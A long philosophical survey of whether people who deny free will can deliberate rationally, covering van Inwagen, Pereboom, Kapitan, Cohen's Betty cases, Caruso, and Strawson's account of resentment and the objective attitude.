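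A weaker principle requires only that the person not believe that an option is closed. On one reading, this means that there is no particular option she believes is closed. The film-goer on his second trip meets that condition, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with his deliberating. Chevarie-Cossette therefore uses a stricter version, in which the person must not believe that at least one of the options is closed, even if she has no idea which. The film-goer and anyone who denies leeway fail this condition, while James easily meets it.

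Sceptics can also escape the objection fairly easily by suspending judgement about leeway, since a philosopher might find the arguments against leeway strong without believing their conclusion. However, she couldn't lean far towards believing it. Chevarie-Cossette thinks that "I shall do it, although it is very unlikely that I can" is almost as bad as "I shall do it, although I can't".

Aron Ralston, the trapped climber, may be a counterexample even to the weaker principle, if he believed that he couldn't cut off his hand. Elizabeth Anscombe's example is a prisoner who is convinced that he will give way under torture but means to hold out. Stuart Hampshire answered that such a prisoner can decide only to resist for as long as possible, which may turn out to be longer than he expected. That answer fits the prisoner but not Irving Thalberg's lifeguard, who sets out to save a swimmer he believes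 to be dead. Chevarie-Cossette falls back on treating them all as he treats Ralston, whose decision he regards as irrational but worth making. These examples all involve desperate people, so they would not much help a sceptic who is making an ordinary decision, such as which film to watch.

### Who has the problem?

Philosophers on both sides, including Pereboom and Nelkin, have usually treated this as a problem for determinists. But a determinist who is also a compatibilist can accept the openness principle and deliberate without inconsistency. Even if compatibilism is false, believing it is not irrational, so her mistake would not make her decisions irrational. Cohen reaches a different result only because his definition of a fully rational deliberator excludes anyone with a false belief about whether determinism rules out leeway, and he assumes that it does.

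A person can also deny leeway without being a determinist. Van Inwagen describes Jane, who is deciding whether to confess or go on deceiving people. Whether she speaks depends on which way an electrical pulse in her brain goes at a fork, and nothing determines which way it goes. It is hard to see how this could be up to Jane. Someone who concludes that no undetermined choice is up to the person making it may think that people lack leeway whether or not determinism is true. Anyone who thinks this has the same difficulty with the two doors.

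Some people who believe in free will have the problem too. John Martin Fischer and Daniel Dennett are willing to concede that people lack leeway, because they think free will and responsibility don't require it. If the openness principle is true, they are no better placed than Pereboom when they choose a film. On the other hand, a sceptic who denies only desert seems to escape. (Nelkin disagrees. She argues that people who deliberate rationally are also committed to thinking of themselves as accountable.)

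Another argument does concern determinism itself. Pećnjak and Anić (2026), in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, argue that if determinism is true, nobody deliberates, whatever they believe. On their account, deliberation is something a person starts, controls and ends. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature control her thoughts, which merely happen in her. By the same reasoning, a determinist in an undetermined world could deliberate, although her belief in determinism would be false.

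This conclusion depends on their assumption that a person does not control a process if earlier events determine it. Compatibilists deny this. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room even though earlier events determine everything it does, and a compatibilist will say that a person who weighs her reasons controls her decision in a much richer way. Pećnjak and Anić need an argument that this is not real control, and their definition of deliberation does not provide one.

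### Is the sceptic really like the man in the room?

A variation on the two-door example suggests that making a decision may not commit you to believing that your options are open. In *Determinist deliberations*, Levy (2006) puts Sally in a room with two doors, one locked and one unlocked. Sally knows that an alien scientist can predict human decisions with perfect accuracy, and that the unlocked door is the one he predicted she would choose. She therefore believes that one door is locked but doesn't know which. Levy thinks she can still deliberate, because which door she goes through depends on what she decides.

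Pećnjak and Anić reply that Sally has nothing to think about. Whichever door she grabs will be the unlocked one, so she may as well grab either. This is true as long as she doesn't care where the doors lead. Suppose one opens onto the car park in pouring rain, and the other onto a covered walkway to the station. If she grabs a door without thinking, she may get soaked, so she has good reason to work out which door she prefers, and she can be confident that it will open. The prediction doesn't make thinking pointless, and neither does determinism.

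Sally's situation is much closer to the sceptic's than that of the man in van Inwagen's room, who might choose a door and find it locked. A sceptic who decides to have the fish does not expect to find that the fish was the option closed to her. A defender of the openness principle could say that both doors are available to Sally in the sense that matters, since either would have been unlocked if she had been going to choose it. But this is the same weak sense in which a diner whose choice was determined could have had the lasagne, and a sceptic can accept that both of her options are available in that sense.

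Chevarie-Cossette accepts part of this. His sceptic, Skye, is deciding whether to run or swim. Unlike the film-goer, she can promise a friend that she will run, because once she has decided to run, she can predict that she will, and so conclude that she can. He still finds two faults. One, which will trouble few sceptics, is that she makes the decision a moment before she is entitled to think that she can carry it out.

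The other is more serious. Suppose Skye decides to visit her mother in two weeks but suspects that she won't go. According to her own theory, she can't do anything that she won't do. So for two weeks she has to keep to a decision while suspecting that she is unable to act on it. Someone who believes in leeway can say, "I probably won't, but I could", and this may help him to go. Most people have made resolutions with this attitude, and a sceptic would need another way to describe them.

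### From inconsistency to freedom

Inconsistent people can still be right, so even if the argument works, it does not show that anyone has leeway. Van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will* suggests a way to get further, although he does not set it out in full:

1. If you deliberate while believing that you have no free will, your beliefs are inconsistent.
2. Having inconsistent beliefs is a defect.
3. It is implausible that there is some truth such that merely believing it would make so basic an activity as deliberation defective.
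4. So it is implausible that people have no free will.

The third premise has some appeal. We expect learning more about the world to help us make decisions. It would be odd for an accurate belief about ourselves to spoil every decision we made, so if a belief did that, we might reasonably suspect that it was inaccurate.

But other truths have this sort of effect. Almost everyone has at least one false belief, and sensible people believe this about themselves. Yet anyone who believes it has beliefs that cannot all be true, because if they were, this one would be false. The philosopher David Makinson drew attention to the problem in 1965 with the example of an author who stands by every sentence in his book but says in the preface that it must contain mistakes. Having beliefs is at least as basic as deliberating, and nobody concludes from this problem that some people must be infallible.

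A defender of van Inwagen could answer that this inconsistency is mild, because it is spread over thousands of beliefs and the author can't tell which of them to give up. The sceptic's inconsistency is between two beliefs that both bear directly on the decision in front of her. That is a fair distinction, but it only shows that her position would be more uncomfortable than the author's. We would still need a reason to think that the truth about human beings is comfortable. The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda considered the possibility that it isn't, and wrote that "the universe is ugly" if people have to presuppose a falsehood whenever they think about what to do.

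Van Inwagen himself later gave a reason to doubt the third premise. In his 2009 chapter, he says that a person who never tried to decide anything would starve in the wild, and would probably have to live in an institution in a civilised society. So evolution would have made us believe we were free whether or not we were, and "evolutionary necessity has scant respect for such niceties as logical consistency". He infers that our holding this belief is no evidence that it is true. If natural selection can force a false belief on everyone who makes decisions, we should not be surprised that someone who recognises the belief as false cannot make decisions consistently.

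He goes on believing in free will anyway. He suggests that anyone who doubts it should think of a serious choice, such as whether to marry someone or to report a superior's misconduct at the risk of losing her job, and ask herself whether she can really believe that the choice isn't up to her. He finds that he can't. He admits he has no idea how an undetermined choice could be up to the person who makes it, but he thinks having no free will would be a greater mystery. He says that if God told him he had none, he would have to take God's word for it, but he would not see how it could be true.

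## Can someone who denies free will decide without contradiction?

Van Inwagen's charge of inconsistency depends on the openness principle, so people who deny leeway usually reject it. They agree that someone making a decision must regard her options as open in some sense. But they think it is enough that she doesn't yet know what she will do and believes that her action depends on what she decides. A determinist can believe this without contradiction. Tomis Kapitan, Dana Nelkin, Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso have all defended versions of this answer, though Nelkin is not a sceptic.

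### "As far as I can tell"

Kapitan imagines a hiker who stops at a fork and tells his companion that he can take either path. The companion asks whether the hiker knows of anything that will cause him to take one rather than the other. The hiker says no, and adds that as far as he can tell the choice is entirely up to him.

Kapitan thinks this answer is accurate as it stands. The hiker believes that he will take the left-hand path if he chooses to and not otherwise. He also believes that nothing he knows or assumes settles which path he will choose. Van Inwagen would add that he must think he is really able to take either, whatever the past was like. Kapitan replies that the hiker's experience could not justify this further belief. By reflecting, the hiker can tell that he hasn't made up his mind, but he can't tell that no past event has already fixed how he will make it up. (If openness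 is partly a matter of ignorance, an all-knowing god could not deliberate, as Kapitan points out.)

Kapitan tests the idea on Nadia, who is buying an ice cream. She dislikes chocolate, which also gives her a rash, and she believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it. So she doesn't deliberate about chocolate, even though she would get it if she asked. That leaves 32 flavours. The local astrologer has told her it is already determined that she won't choose a particular one of them, but she doesn't know which. On van Inwagen's view, if she believes the astrologer, she can't rationally decide what to order. Kapitan finds this unreasonable. Nadia is hungry, she will get whatever she chooses, and she won't choose well unless she thinks about it. He says the same would hold if she were a full determinist and believed that the past had ruled out every flavour but one.

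This also explains why a determinist is not like a customer whose waiter says that ninety-nine of the hundred dishes are unavailable. The customer might choose one of those dishes and be disappointed. Nadia can't be disappointed in this way by the flavours she is causally determined not to choose, because every tub in the shop is full.

Kapitan admits that his opponents may not share this intuition, and suggests that perhaps only experimental psychology could settle the disagreement.

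### Pereboom's two conditions

Pereboom gave what is now the standard version of the answer in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), and Caruso adopts it. It has two parts. The first, epistemic openness, concerns what the person knows. To deliberate rationally among several actions, she must meet two requirements for each of them:

1. She is not certain that she will do it, and not certain that she won't.
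2. Either (a) her doing it is consistent with everything she is treating as settled, or (b) it is inconsistent with something she is treating as settled, but she doesn't believe that it is.

The first requirement concerns certainty, so a diner who has the fish every Friday and strongly suspects he will have it today can still consider the lasagne.

In the second, a person treats something as settled if she believes it and ignores any doubts about it when making her decision. The diner may slightly doubt that the kitchen is still open, but he ignores that doubt while he reads the menu. Clause (b) allows for people who haven't worked out what follows from their beliefs. Suppose the diner treats it as settled that he will spend no more than £20, and the fish costs £17 and the chips £4. He can rationally consider having both until he adds up the prices.

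Kapitan describes a similar case. Mr Hawkins decides in the morning to take his son bowling at three o'clock, and asks his secretary to remind him at 2.45. At 2.44 he has forgotten the plan and is wondering whether to play golf at three.

Some philosophers think people can deliberate even when they are certain what they will do. Chevarie-Cossette mentions a chess novice whose instructor has told him to castle. The novice knows he will castle, but first he wants to see why it is a good move. If he is deliberating about whether to castle, Pereboom's first requirement is too strict. But it seems more natural to say that he is trying to understand a decision his instructor has made for him. If he began to consider moving his queen instead, he would no longer be certain that he was going to castle.

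Pereboom's second condition, deliberative efficacy, concerns what the person's thinking will achieve. To deliberate rationally about whether to do A or B, she must believe the following:

1. If her deliberation led her to judge that A was best, then under normal conditions she would do A on the basis of that deliberation.
2. The same is true of B.

The phrase "on the basis of that deliberation" rules out effects of the wrong kind. When the eccentric dean gives you a job for deliberating about one he has not offered, your deliberation gets you the job, but not through a decision to accept it. The phrase "under normal conditions" allows for weakness of will. In Cohen's example, a millionaire can deliberate about how much of her income to give to charity even though she knows she may end up giving less than she thinks she ought to.

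Chevarie-Cossette suggests two changes to the wording. He would replace "judged that A was best" with "chose A", because people sometimes have to pick between options that seem equally good. He also thinks that "believe" is too strong. If James is choosing between two streets and has no opinion about roadworks, he doesn't positively believe that his choice will get him to work by the street he picks. It should be enough that he doesn't believe it won't.

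### Why the diner passes and the man with two doors fails

Suppose that the diner denies leeway. He treats it as settled that the past has ruled out either the fish or the lasagne, but he doesn't know which, so each choice is consistent with everything he treats as settled. He therefore meets the first condition. He meets the second because he believes that he would order the fish if he judged it best, and the lasagne if he judged that best. He can believe both even though he thinks that only one of these judgements was ever going to occur. As with calling the doctor in the lazy argument, his thinking can help to bring about a result that the past had already fixed.

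Van Inwagen's man knows that one of his two doors is locked, but not which. He also meets the first condition, but he fails the second because he knows there is a door he would not get through even if he judged it the best way out. The film-goer who knows that one of two films isn't showing fails in the same way. Sceptics can therefore agree that neither person can rationally deliberate, and explain why without using the openness principle. Their explanation doesn't apply to someone who merely denies leeway, since she thinks she will carry out whichever decision she makes.

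Nelkin has a slightly different explanation. She thinks a rational deliberator must regard her own deliberation as what explains why she does one thing rather than another, such as ordering an appetiser rather than a salad. If the man in the room leaves by the left-hand door, the lock explains why he used that door rather than the other, and his deliberation doesn't. Hilary Bok had already made a similar point in 1998, saying that the man's deliberation makes no difference to which door opens.

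### The missed putt and the red sugar balls

In *Deliberation and the Possibility of Skepticism*, Chevarie-Cossette objects to the efficacy condition, using a simple version on which, to deliberate, you must presume that you would carry out whichever option you decided on. He argues that the condition rules out some people who are deliberating perfectly well and admits others who are not.

A golfer deciding whether to hole a putt from the left or from the right need not presume that he will hole it either way. He may think that he will probably miss. Even if we say that he is really deciding which side to hit the ball from, he may doubt that he will make contact if he means to hit it very hard. We would then have to say that he is deciding which side to try to hit it from. But sometimes people can't even presume that they will try. Chevarie-Cossette can deliberate about whether to phone his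 mother tomorrow, although he is so forgetful that he may not try.

His other example is a man with a phobia of anything that makes him think of red blood cells. Someone offers him a bowl of red sugar balls. If he decided to eat one, he would, since he is physically able to, but he knows that he can't decide to. He meets the condition, yet it seems irrational for him to deliberate whether to eat one.

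Both examples come from an older debate. G. E. Moore had suggested that "I can do it" means roughly "I will do it if I choose to". J. L. Austin replied with a short putt that he missed but could have holed, and Keith Lehrer replied with the sugar balls. Many philosophers concluded that "can" does not reduce to "would if one chose". Chevarie-Cossette uses this history to construct a dilemma:

1. Either "can" reduces to some version of "would if one chose", or it does not.
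2. If it does, people can often do otherwise, because they often would have done otherwise if they had chosen to. So they have free will.
3. If it does not, the cases that defeat the reduction also defeat the efficacy condition.
4. So either people have free will, or sceptics have no substitute for the openness principle.

He adds that repairing the condition will not help, because Moore's defenders can make the same repair. If we require only that the golfer would hole the putt in several situations very like his own, we can say for the same reason that Austin was able to hole his putt, and Moore's account of "can" survives as well.

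The third premise is doubtful in the case of the sugar balls. Moore holds that being able to do something just means that one would do it if one chose, so a single person who fits this description but lacks the ability refutes him. Pereboom says only that believing something like this is one requirement for deliberating rationally. Even if the phobic man meets that requirement, he isn't a counterexample, because he fails another by being certain that he won't eat the sugar balls.

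Chevarie-Cossette anticipates this and changes the example. The man now knows that he has a mental block about choosing one of two things, but not which one, so he is no longer certain about either. However, Pereboom's wording starts from what the person judges best, not from what he decides. If the man judged it best to take the thing he has a block about, he still wouldn't take it. That is enough to exclude him, unless his block counts as a departure from "normal conditions" that we must set aside. Chevarie-Cossette is right that people often decide without finding a conclusive reason for either option, and Pereboom's wording needs some adjustment to cover them, but this man's difficulty comes from his block, not from having equally good options.

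The putt is a harder case, because missing putts is normal. Kapitan allowed for this in 1986 by saying that a person who doubts he will succeed need only think that his choice would probably work. Pereboom has also considered a weaker version, on which the person need only believe that she *might* do what she judged best. But if a fair chance is enough, the man with two doors could claim to have a fair chance, because as far as he knows, each door is as likely to be unlocked as the other.

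A better distinction between the golfer and the man with two doors is that the side from which the golfer hits the ball affects where it goes, even if he often misses, while the man's preference between the doors doesn't affect which one he can leave by. This suggests a rule, close to what Bok and Nelkin say, that you can't rationally deliberate between two options if you believe that the same one would be ruled out whichever you judged best. The rule excludes the man with two doors, the film-goer and the man with the mental block, but allows the golfer, the forgetful son and the diner who denies leeway.

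It also gives a sensible answer in another of Chevarie-Cossette's examples. Mike, a police officer who has taken bribes throughout his career, is wondering whether to take one more. If he is sure that he will take the money whatever he concludes, it is hard to see why he is thinking about it. If he only thinks this likely, he can deliberate, and he may end up refusing the bribe.

Chevarie-Cossette would probably reply that this rule brings back the first half of his dilemma. If what people do depends on what they judge best, why not say that they could have done otherwise? He replies this way to attempts to explain good deliberation by its causal role, since compatibilists sometimes explain free will in the same way. But people could then have done otherwise only in the weak sense in which Luke, the agoraphobic, could have gone out. A sceptic can accept that people have this weaker ability,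 and rely on it whenever she decides, while still denying leeway.

Chevarie-Cossette calls it ad hoc to use one sense of "can" for making decisions and another for free will, since people exercise their freedom in making decisions, if they ever do. He also points out that "I am not free to swim this afternoon, but I shall" sounds as absurd as "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot". It does, but probably because we assume the speaker has another engagement. Suppose she says instead, "The past has already fixed whether I swim this afternoon, and I've decided that I shall." A friend would find this an odd thing to say, but would understand that she plans to swim.

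A compatibilist may still ask why she won't call the weaker ability free will, when she depends on it all day. Her best answer is probably that this ability isn't enough to make anyone deserve blame.

### Sceptics who deny only desert

A sceptic who gives this answer may not need to deny leeway. If she denies only desert, she can accept either half of the dilemma. If "can" means "would if one chose", then people can often do otherwise, which she never denied. If the efficacy condition fails instead, she can accept the openness principle and presume that her options are open, like anyone else who believes in leeway.

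Chevarie-Cossette says that the first outcome would leave scepticism about responsibility "groundless". That is true of the scepticism of hard determinists who think that nobody is responsible because nobody could have done otherwise. But he notes that many current sceptics avoid this argument, because their main opponents think that people can be responsible even if they could not have done otherwise.

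Pereboom relies instead on an argument about manipulation. In his story, Professor Plum kills White. In the first version, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain so that he decides to do it. In the second, they program him at the beginning of his life, and in the third, his community's training has the same effect. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first version, and that no difference between one version and the next is important enough to make him deserve it in the last. In every version, Plum would presumably have spared White if he had decided to. He therefore could have spared him in Moore's sense of "can", but this doesn't answer the argument.

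Caruso is an intermediate case. He is a determinist who thinks determinism rules out the kind of control that desert requires, because people's actions come from causes beyond their control. If the dilemma persuaded him that he can do otherwise in Moore's sense, he could say so and still deny that anyone deserves blame.

Chevarie-Cossette advises sceptics not to claim that people lack leeway, either as a reason for their view or as a consequence of it. Sceptics who are undecided about determinism can easily take this advice, but those who accept determinism and think it rules out leeway cannot.

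### Betty's buttons

Cohen uses Pereboom's manipulation argument against Pereboom's own account of deliberation. He imagines Betty, who can press one of two buttons. The left one gives her $1,000, and the right one gives the money to the charity Oxfam. She has debts and would like the money, but she believes Oxfam would use it to help people who are much worse off. She knows that she is often selfish, though not always.

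Betty also believes that a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin to settle which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will make her slightly more selfish, in which case she will press the left button, or slightly less selfish, in which case she will press the right one. She doesn't know how the coin landed.

Cohen argues that Betty meets both of Pereboom's conditions. She isn't certain which button she will press, and nothing she treats as settled rules out either. She also believes that under normal conditions she would press whichever button she judged best, though she doesn't believe that conditions are normal today. Yet it seems she can't rationally deliberate about which button to press. Nelkin, on the other side of this debate, has the same intuition about a similar case.

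Cohen supports the intuition with a principle that he calls "Causal Influence". Suppose you believe all of these things:

1. Someone will do one of two things, but not both.
2. You cannot causally contribute to their doing either.
3. If they do the first, then given the laws of nature, a certain event will happen.
4. If they do the second, then given the laws of nature, it will not happen.

Then, according to Cohen, you cannot rationally deliberate about whether to let the event happen. His example is Alex, who is watching billiards on television. The next player will strike the cue ball either to the left, pocketing the number 14 ball, or to the right, pocketing the number 7. It would be silly for Alex to deliberate about which ball to allow into the pocket. Cohen thinks Betty is in the same position, because she can't affect what the neuroscientists do.

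He then changes what Betty believes, one step at a time:

1. The neuroscientists will influence her while she deliberates.
2. Neuroscientists tossed the coin long ago, and programmed her at the beginning of her life to press the button it selected.
3. Her community's training, which ended before she was able to resist it, shaped her reasoning so that she will press a particular button.
4. She had a normal upbringing, and the past and the laws of nature determine which button she will press.

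Betty doesn't know in any of the cases which button it will be. Cohen sees no relevant difference between one case and the next. If he is right, and Betty can't rationally deliberate in the first case, then she can't in the last, which describes what every determinist believes about their own decisions.

A critic might say that the first three cases are different because other people are interfering with Betty. Cohen doubts that this matters. If the neuroscientists' conscious intentions were what stopped Betty from deliberating, she could start again once she learned that they were philosophical zombies, beings who behave like people but have no conscious experience.

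### Do the causes run through Betty?

Caruso thinks that Betty can rationally deliberate in all four cases. He starts from the last case, which matches how he understands his own decisions, such as what to wear in the morning. He agrees with Cohen that the cases don't differ in any way that matters, so he concludes that she can deliberate in the first case too.

Caruso therefore has to explain why Betty is not like Alex. He answers that nothing Alex wants or decides helps to cause the billiards shot, whereas the causes that lead Betty to press a button run through her own motives and decision. He proposes that the only influence a deliberator needs is for the causes of her action to pass through her as an agent and for the action to result from her decision.

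Cohen had considered a reply like this. He saw that he could add an exception to his principle for events that involve the person's own decisions, and that Alex would then still be unable to deliberate while Betty could. He rejected the exception as ad hoc, but he didn't expect his opponents to agree, and he called the result a "stalemate". Caruso does disagree, because he thinks that whether something is your own decision is obviously relevant to whether you can deliberate about it. Neither says much more on the point.

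Caruso is probably right about the principle. Cohen bases it on the single case of a man watching television, and we shouldn't expect a rule about other people's billiards shots to hold for our own decisions. But Caruso may not need to defend Betty's deliberation in the first case. Cohen sets out what she believes will happen there, depending on what the neuroscientists do and which button she judges best:

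| | She judges it best to give the money to Oxfam | She judges it best to keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| **They make her more selfish** | She presses left and keeps it | She presses left and keeps it |
| **They make her less selfish** | She presses right and gives it away | She presses right and gives it away |

In each row, the result is the same whichever button she thinks is better. Her decision causes her to press the button, as Caruso says, but her opinion doesn't affect her decision, so she has little reason to form one.

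Betty believes that the coin has ruled out one of the buttons, whichever she judges best. An ordinary determinist thinks instead that the past fixed which button she would judge best, and that she pressed it because she judged it best. If she had judged the other button best, she would have pressed that one. So a sceptic can agree with Cohen that Betty can't rationally deliberate in the first case, but deny that the last case is relevantly similar. The rule that excluded the man with two doors also excludes Betty, because of her belief about the coin. Pereboom's condition failed to exclude her only because it includes the words "under normal conditions".

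The second and third cases depend on how the programming works. If it leads Betty to judge a particular button best, she is like an ordinary determinist, and if it overrides her judgement, she is like the Betty of the first case.

Cohen says he designed the cases so that Betty has the same beliefs in each about what would have happened if things had been slightly different. But if her judgement has no effect in the last case either, it isn't a case of ordinary determinism. Someone who believes she will press the left button whatever she concludes is much closer to a fatalist.

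Cohen also compares Betty to Brian, who is supervising a children's party when a friend texts to ask for help moving furniture that evening. Brian thinks it would be best to help, but he suspects that the party will leave him feeling too selfish to go. He can still deliberate, and Cohen thinks that an outside influence on Betty's selfishness is no different in kind. Perhaps so, but Brian thinks only that he *may* ignore his own judgement, while Betty is sure that hers will make no difference.

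### Is the decision "up to her"?

Cohen has another reason for linking deliberation to responsibility. Caruso accepts Pereboom's argument that Plum doesn't deserve blame, but rejects Cohen's argument about Betty. He can do both only if responsibility requires a kind of control that deliberation doesn't. Cohen points out that someone could then deliberate rationally about what to do while knowing that what she does is not up to her, which he finds surprising.

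A sceptic about free will can think that her actions are usually up to her, in the sense that she will do whatever she decides to do. She denies that they are ever up to her in the sense that nothing outside her control explains why she decided as she did. That may affect whether she deserves any credit for giving money to Oxfam, but it doesn't help her decide whether to give it.

In *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019), David Widerker argues that Pereboom still hasn't explained why a determinist can deliberate rationally when people in some other situations can't. *Defending Pereboom's deliberation-compatibilism from Widerker's objections*, a post on a philosophy forum, describes Widerker's thought experiment. Jones takes part in a study in which researchers rearrange his brain while he sleeps. Soon after he wakes up, it will seem to him that he is composing a poem.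 The researchers tell him this and he believes them. Widerker thinks Jones should regard his impression of composing the poem as an illusion, because the researchers determine what he will think and write. He thinks that someone who believes she doesn't determine the course of her deliberation should likewise regard her impression of controlling it as an illusion.

Jones does have reason to disown the poem, because the researchers seem to have chosen the words for him. If they had only sharpened his ear for rhythm and left him to write, he could fairly call the poem his own. Poets who think they owe their talent to their parents and their reading don't usually conclude that their poems aren't their own. Similarly, a determinist thinks that earlier causes gave her the preferences and the ability to reason that she uses to make decisions, which is different from thinking that somebody else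 makes them for her.

### Levy's demand

Levy thinks sceptics must show both that their beliefs are consistent when they deliberate and that believing in determinism while deliberating doesn't put people under great psychological strain. He argued in 2006 that the cases philosophers had used up to then did not show the second.

Someone can have consistent beliefs and still be uncomfortable acting on them. A visitor standing on a glass floor at the top of a tower may know that it will hold her and still find it hard to think about what to have for dinner. If determinists felt like this whenever they had a decision to make, Pereboom's two conditions would not be much comfort to them.

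Levy intends the case of Sally and the alien's prediction to meet both demands. Her beliefs do seem consistent, and we can easily imagine her choosing a door calmly. But thought experiments are better for testing whether beliefs are consistent than for showing how people who held them would feel. Sally's choice of a door and Caruso's choice of a shirt also take only a moment, so we can learn little from them about how a determinist would feel while deciding whether to leave her husband.

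People who deny free will could perhaps get used to a sense of freedom they believe is false, as people get used to optical illusions. Two lines may still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal, and few people find this a strain. Information Philosopher, a reference website, quotes a passage in which Nelkin rejects this comparison. She says we are subject to perceptual illusions because of our physiology, but have a sense of freedom because we are rational deliberators. If so, that sense may be harder to set aside while deliberating than an illusion about a line's length.

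Kapitan would say that there may be no illusion to get used to. If the hiker's sense of freedom is just that he hasn't made up his mind and believes his choice will be effective, then it is accurate, and a determinist can have it too. Whether this is all that people feel when they deliberate is partly a question about experience. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (Honma 2025) surveys the debate over whether that experience is compatible with determinism.

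The strain is probably greatest when a decision takes a long time to carry out. Someone giving up smoking, like Skye with the visit to her mother, may doubt for months that he will manage it. If he believes in leeway, he can tell himself that he could succeed. A determinist who denies leeway can tell herself that the harder she tries, the more likely she is to succeed. This is true and gives her a reason to try, but by the third day without a cigarette she may want stronger reassurance.

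## Can people stop treating one another as responsible?

A sceptic who denies only desert can make decisions like everyone else, but resentment is a problem for her because it seems to imply that people can deserve blame. Critics say she can't help resenting people who let her down, feeling grateful for kindness, or feeling guilty when she is unkind.

The best-known source for this view is *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson. Strawson says he does not know what the thesis of determinism is, but he thinks we can still work out how it should affect our treatment of each other by looking at what already makes us stop resenting people.

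### A broken promise

Suppose Nora promises to drive her friend Tom to hospital for an operation he has waited months for. She doesn't turn up, and he loses his place on the list. Tom minds losing the operation, but he also minds how little she seems to care about him. In Strawson's example, someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent the second person far more.

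Tom might then learn that a lorry hit Nora's car on the way. His resentment will vanish, and he will go on treating her as he always has. Strawson says that excuses like this one, or "she didn't know", show that the injury was consistent with goodwill, without suggesting that Nora is the wrong sort of person to resent. If Tom learns instead that she met friends for breakfast and couldn't be bothered to come, he will resent it more. She may ask him to forgive her, which on Strawson's account involves admitting that he could properly resent her attitude, and disowning that attitude. If he forgives her, he accepts this and gives up his resentment.

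Or Tom might learn that Nora is having a psychotic episode and believes that spies run the hospital. He will then probably take what Strawson calls the objective attitude. He will wonder what is wrong with her, who should look after her and how he will get to his next appointment. Someone who takes this attitude sees the other person as a case to manage, treat, train or perhaps just avoid. He may feel pity, fear or even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or the love that two adults feel for each other. In Strawson's view, Tom can talk to Nora but can only pretend to reason with her.

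People sometimes take the objective attitude to healthy adults too, for example as a refuge from "the strains of involvement". If Nora has let Tom down five times, he may stop being angry and plan around her unreliability as he would around bad weather. Strawson thinks nobody can keep this up for long with a normal person, and Tom is more likely to end the friendship.

### Could we, and should we?

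Determinism does not imply that everyone who hurts someone has an excuse like Nora's accident. Nor does it imply that everyone is psychotic. Strawson concludes that neither of the usual reasons for giving up resentment would apply to everyone if determinism were true. People might still respond to the theory by taking the objective attitude to everybody, all the time. He makes two separate claims about this:

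1. We could not do it. It is "practically inconceivable", because our commitment to ordinary relationships is too deep for a theory to remove.
2. Even if we could choose, the truth of determinism would not make it rational. We could choose rationally only by weighing what human life would gain and lose.

The first claim is about psychology. Strawson says in his later book *Skepticism and Naturalism*, in a passage that McKenna and Russell quote, that we are disposed to these attitudes by nature and that no argument that they are unjustified can remove this disposition. He compares it to induction, the habit of drawing conclusions about what we haven't observed from what we have observed. People still rely on induction, even though Hume pointed out that we can't justify it.

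The second claim would matter even to someone who had trained herself out of resentment, but it is less convincing. If nobody deserves blame, then Nora doesn't deserve the pain that Tom's resentment causes her, which makes that pain a greater loss. So whether the sceptic is right affects the choice even if we consider only gains and losses.

The argument leading up to these claims also has a gap. Strawson says that abnormality can't be the universal condition, which is true if "abnormal" means unusual. But Nora is excused during her psychotic episode because she lacks some ability, and everyone could lack an ability. Pereboom's manipulation argument about Professor Plum is meant to show that determinism would give everyone an excuse.

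Strawson would say that we can criticise particular cases of resentment but can't ask for a justification of the whole practice. Pereboom doesn't need to ask for one, because he starts with a man whom most of us would already excuse and asks us to judge other people consistently. Compatibilists have to answer this argument, and could reply that the cases differ.

### Protest without resentment

Pereboom denies that giving up desert would leave us with only the objective attitude. On his view, Tom can be sad about what Nora did and still insist that she treat him better. If she won't, he can stop relying on her. He thinks sorrow and moral protest can do most of what anger does, without implying that Nora deserves to suffer.

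Tamler Sommers (2007), in *The Objective Attitude*, agrees with Strawson that sceptics must take the objective attitude to everyone, but by this he means only that they must see people as natural things who can't deserve praise or blame. He complains that Strawson offers "little or no argument" that someone who sees people this way can't reason or quarrel with them. He suggests, probably rightly, that Pereboom may be using the term "objective attitude" differently.

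Both sceptics have a good case here. Tom couldn't reason with Nora during her psychotic episode because her delusions stopped her from responding to reasons. She had no delusions when she went to breakfast. Even if Tom becomes a sceptic, she can still understand why he is upset and tell him something that changes his mind. Sommers sometimes forgets this himself. He imagines a sceptic called Sally who thinks a burglar could have refrained from robbing her house only in the sense that a tree could have refrained from falling on it. But a burglar, unlike a tree, can sometimes be stopped by threats or arguments.

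A defender of Strawson could say that Tom's protest is hollow. Strawson thinks that demanding goodwill from people just is being prone to resent them when they don't show it. If Tom will only ever be sad, it is not clear what his insisting consists of. Tom could answer that he will end the friendship if she does it again, and that sadness can be as hard to face as anger. Many people remember a parent saying "I'm not angry, just disappointed" and how much worse that felt, though perhaps it felt worse because they took it as blame.

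### Love, gratitude and forgiveness

The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks that if we all took the objective attitude, we would choose our friends as we now choose clothes or furniture. Sommers replies that we would still choose them for their jokes, their company and what we have been through together. W. S. Anglin says that if he learned that his wife's love was only the inevitable product of some childhood experience, the relationship would take on "a strange and dark colour". Sommers admits that he would be disturbed if a hypnotist had made someone love him. But all love has causes, and nobody doubts a dog's affection just because it began with regular meals.

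Sommers's argument would be stronger if he explained what is wrong with love produced by hypnosis. A hypnotised wife would presumably love her husband whatever he was like. A wife who learned in childhood to value kindness loves him partly because he is kind, and would notice if he stopped being kind. People mostly want others to love them for what they are like, and that doesn't require leeway or desert.

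Gratitude also seems possible without holding people responsible. A stranger finds Sally's wallet and drives to her house to return it. Sommers says that Sally can warmly appreciate the woman and what she did, while believing that luck made her so considerate. He compares part of this feeling to being grateful for a cool breeze. The comparison understates Sally's gratitude, because she is responding to the woman's goodwill, which a breeze doesn't have. Strawson thinks gratitude is a response to goodwill.

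However, if gratitude can survive as a response to goodwill, then perhaps resentment can survive as a response to ill will. Sommers needs a reason to treat them differently, since he wants Sally to keep her gratitude and resist her resentment. The best reason is probably that resentment makes people want to hurt each other, and making someone suffer requires a justification that thanking them does not.

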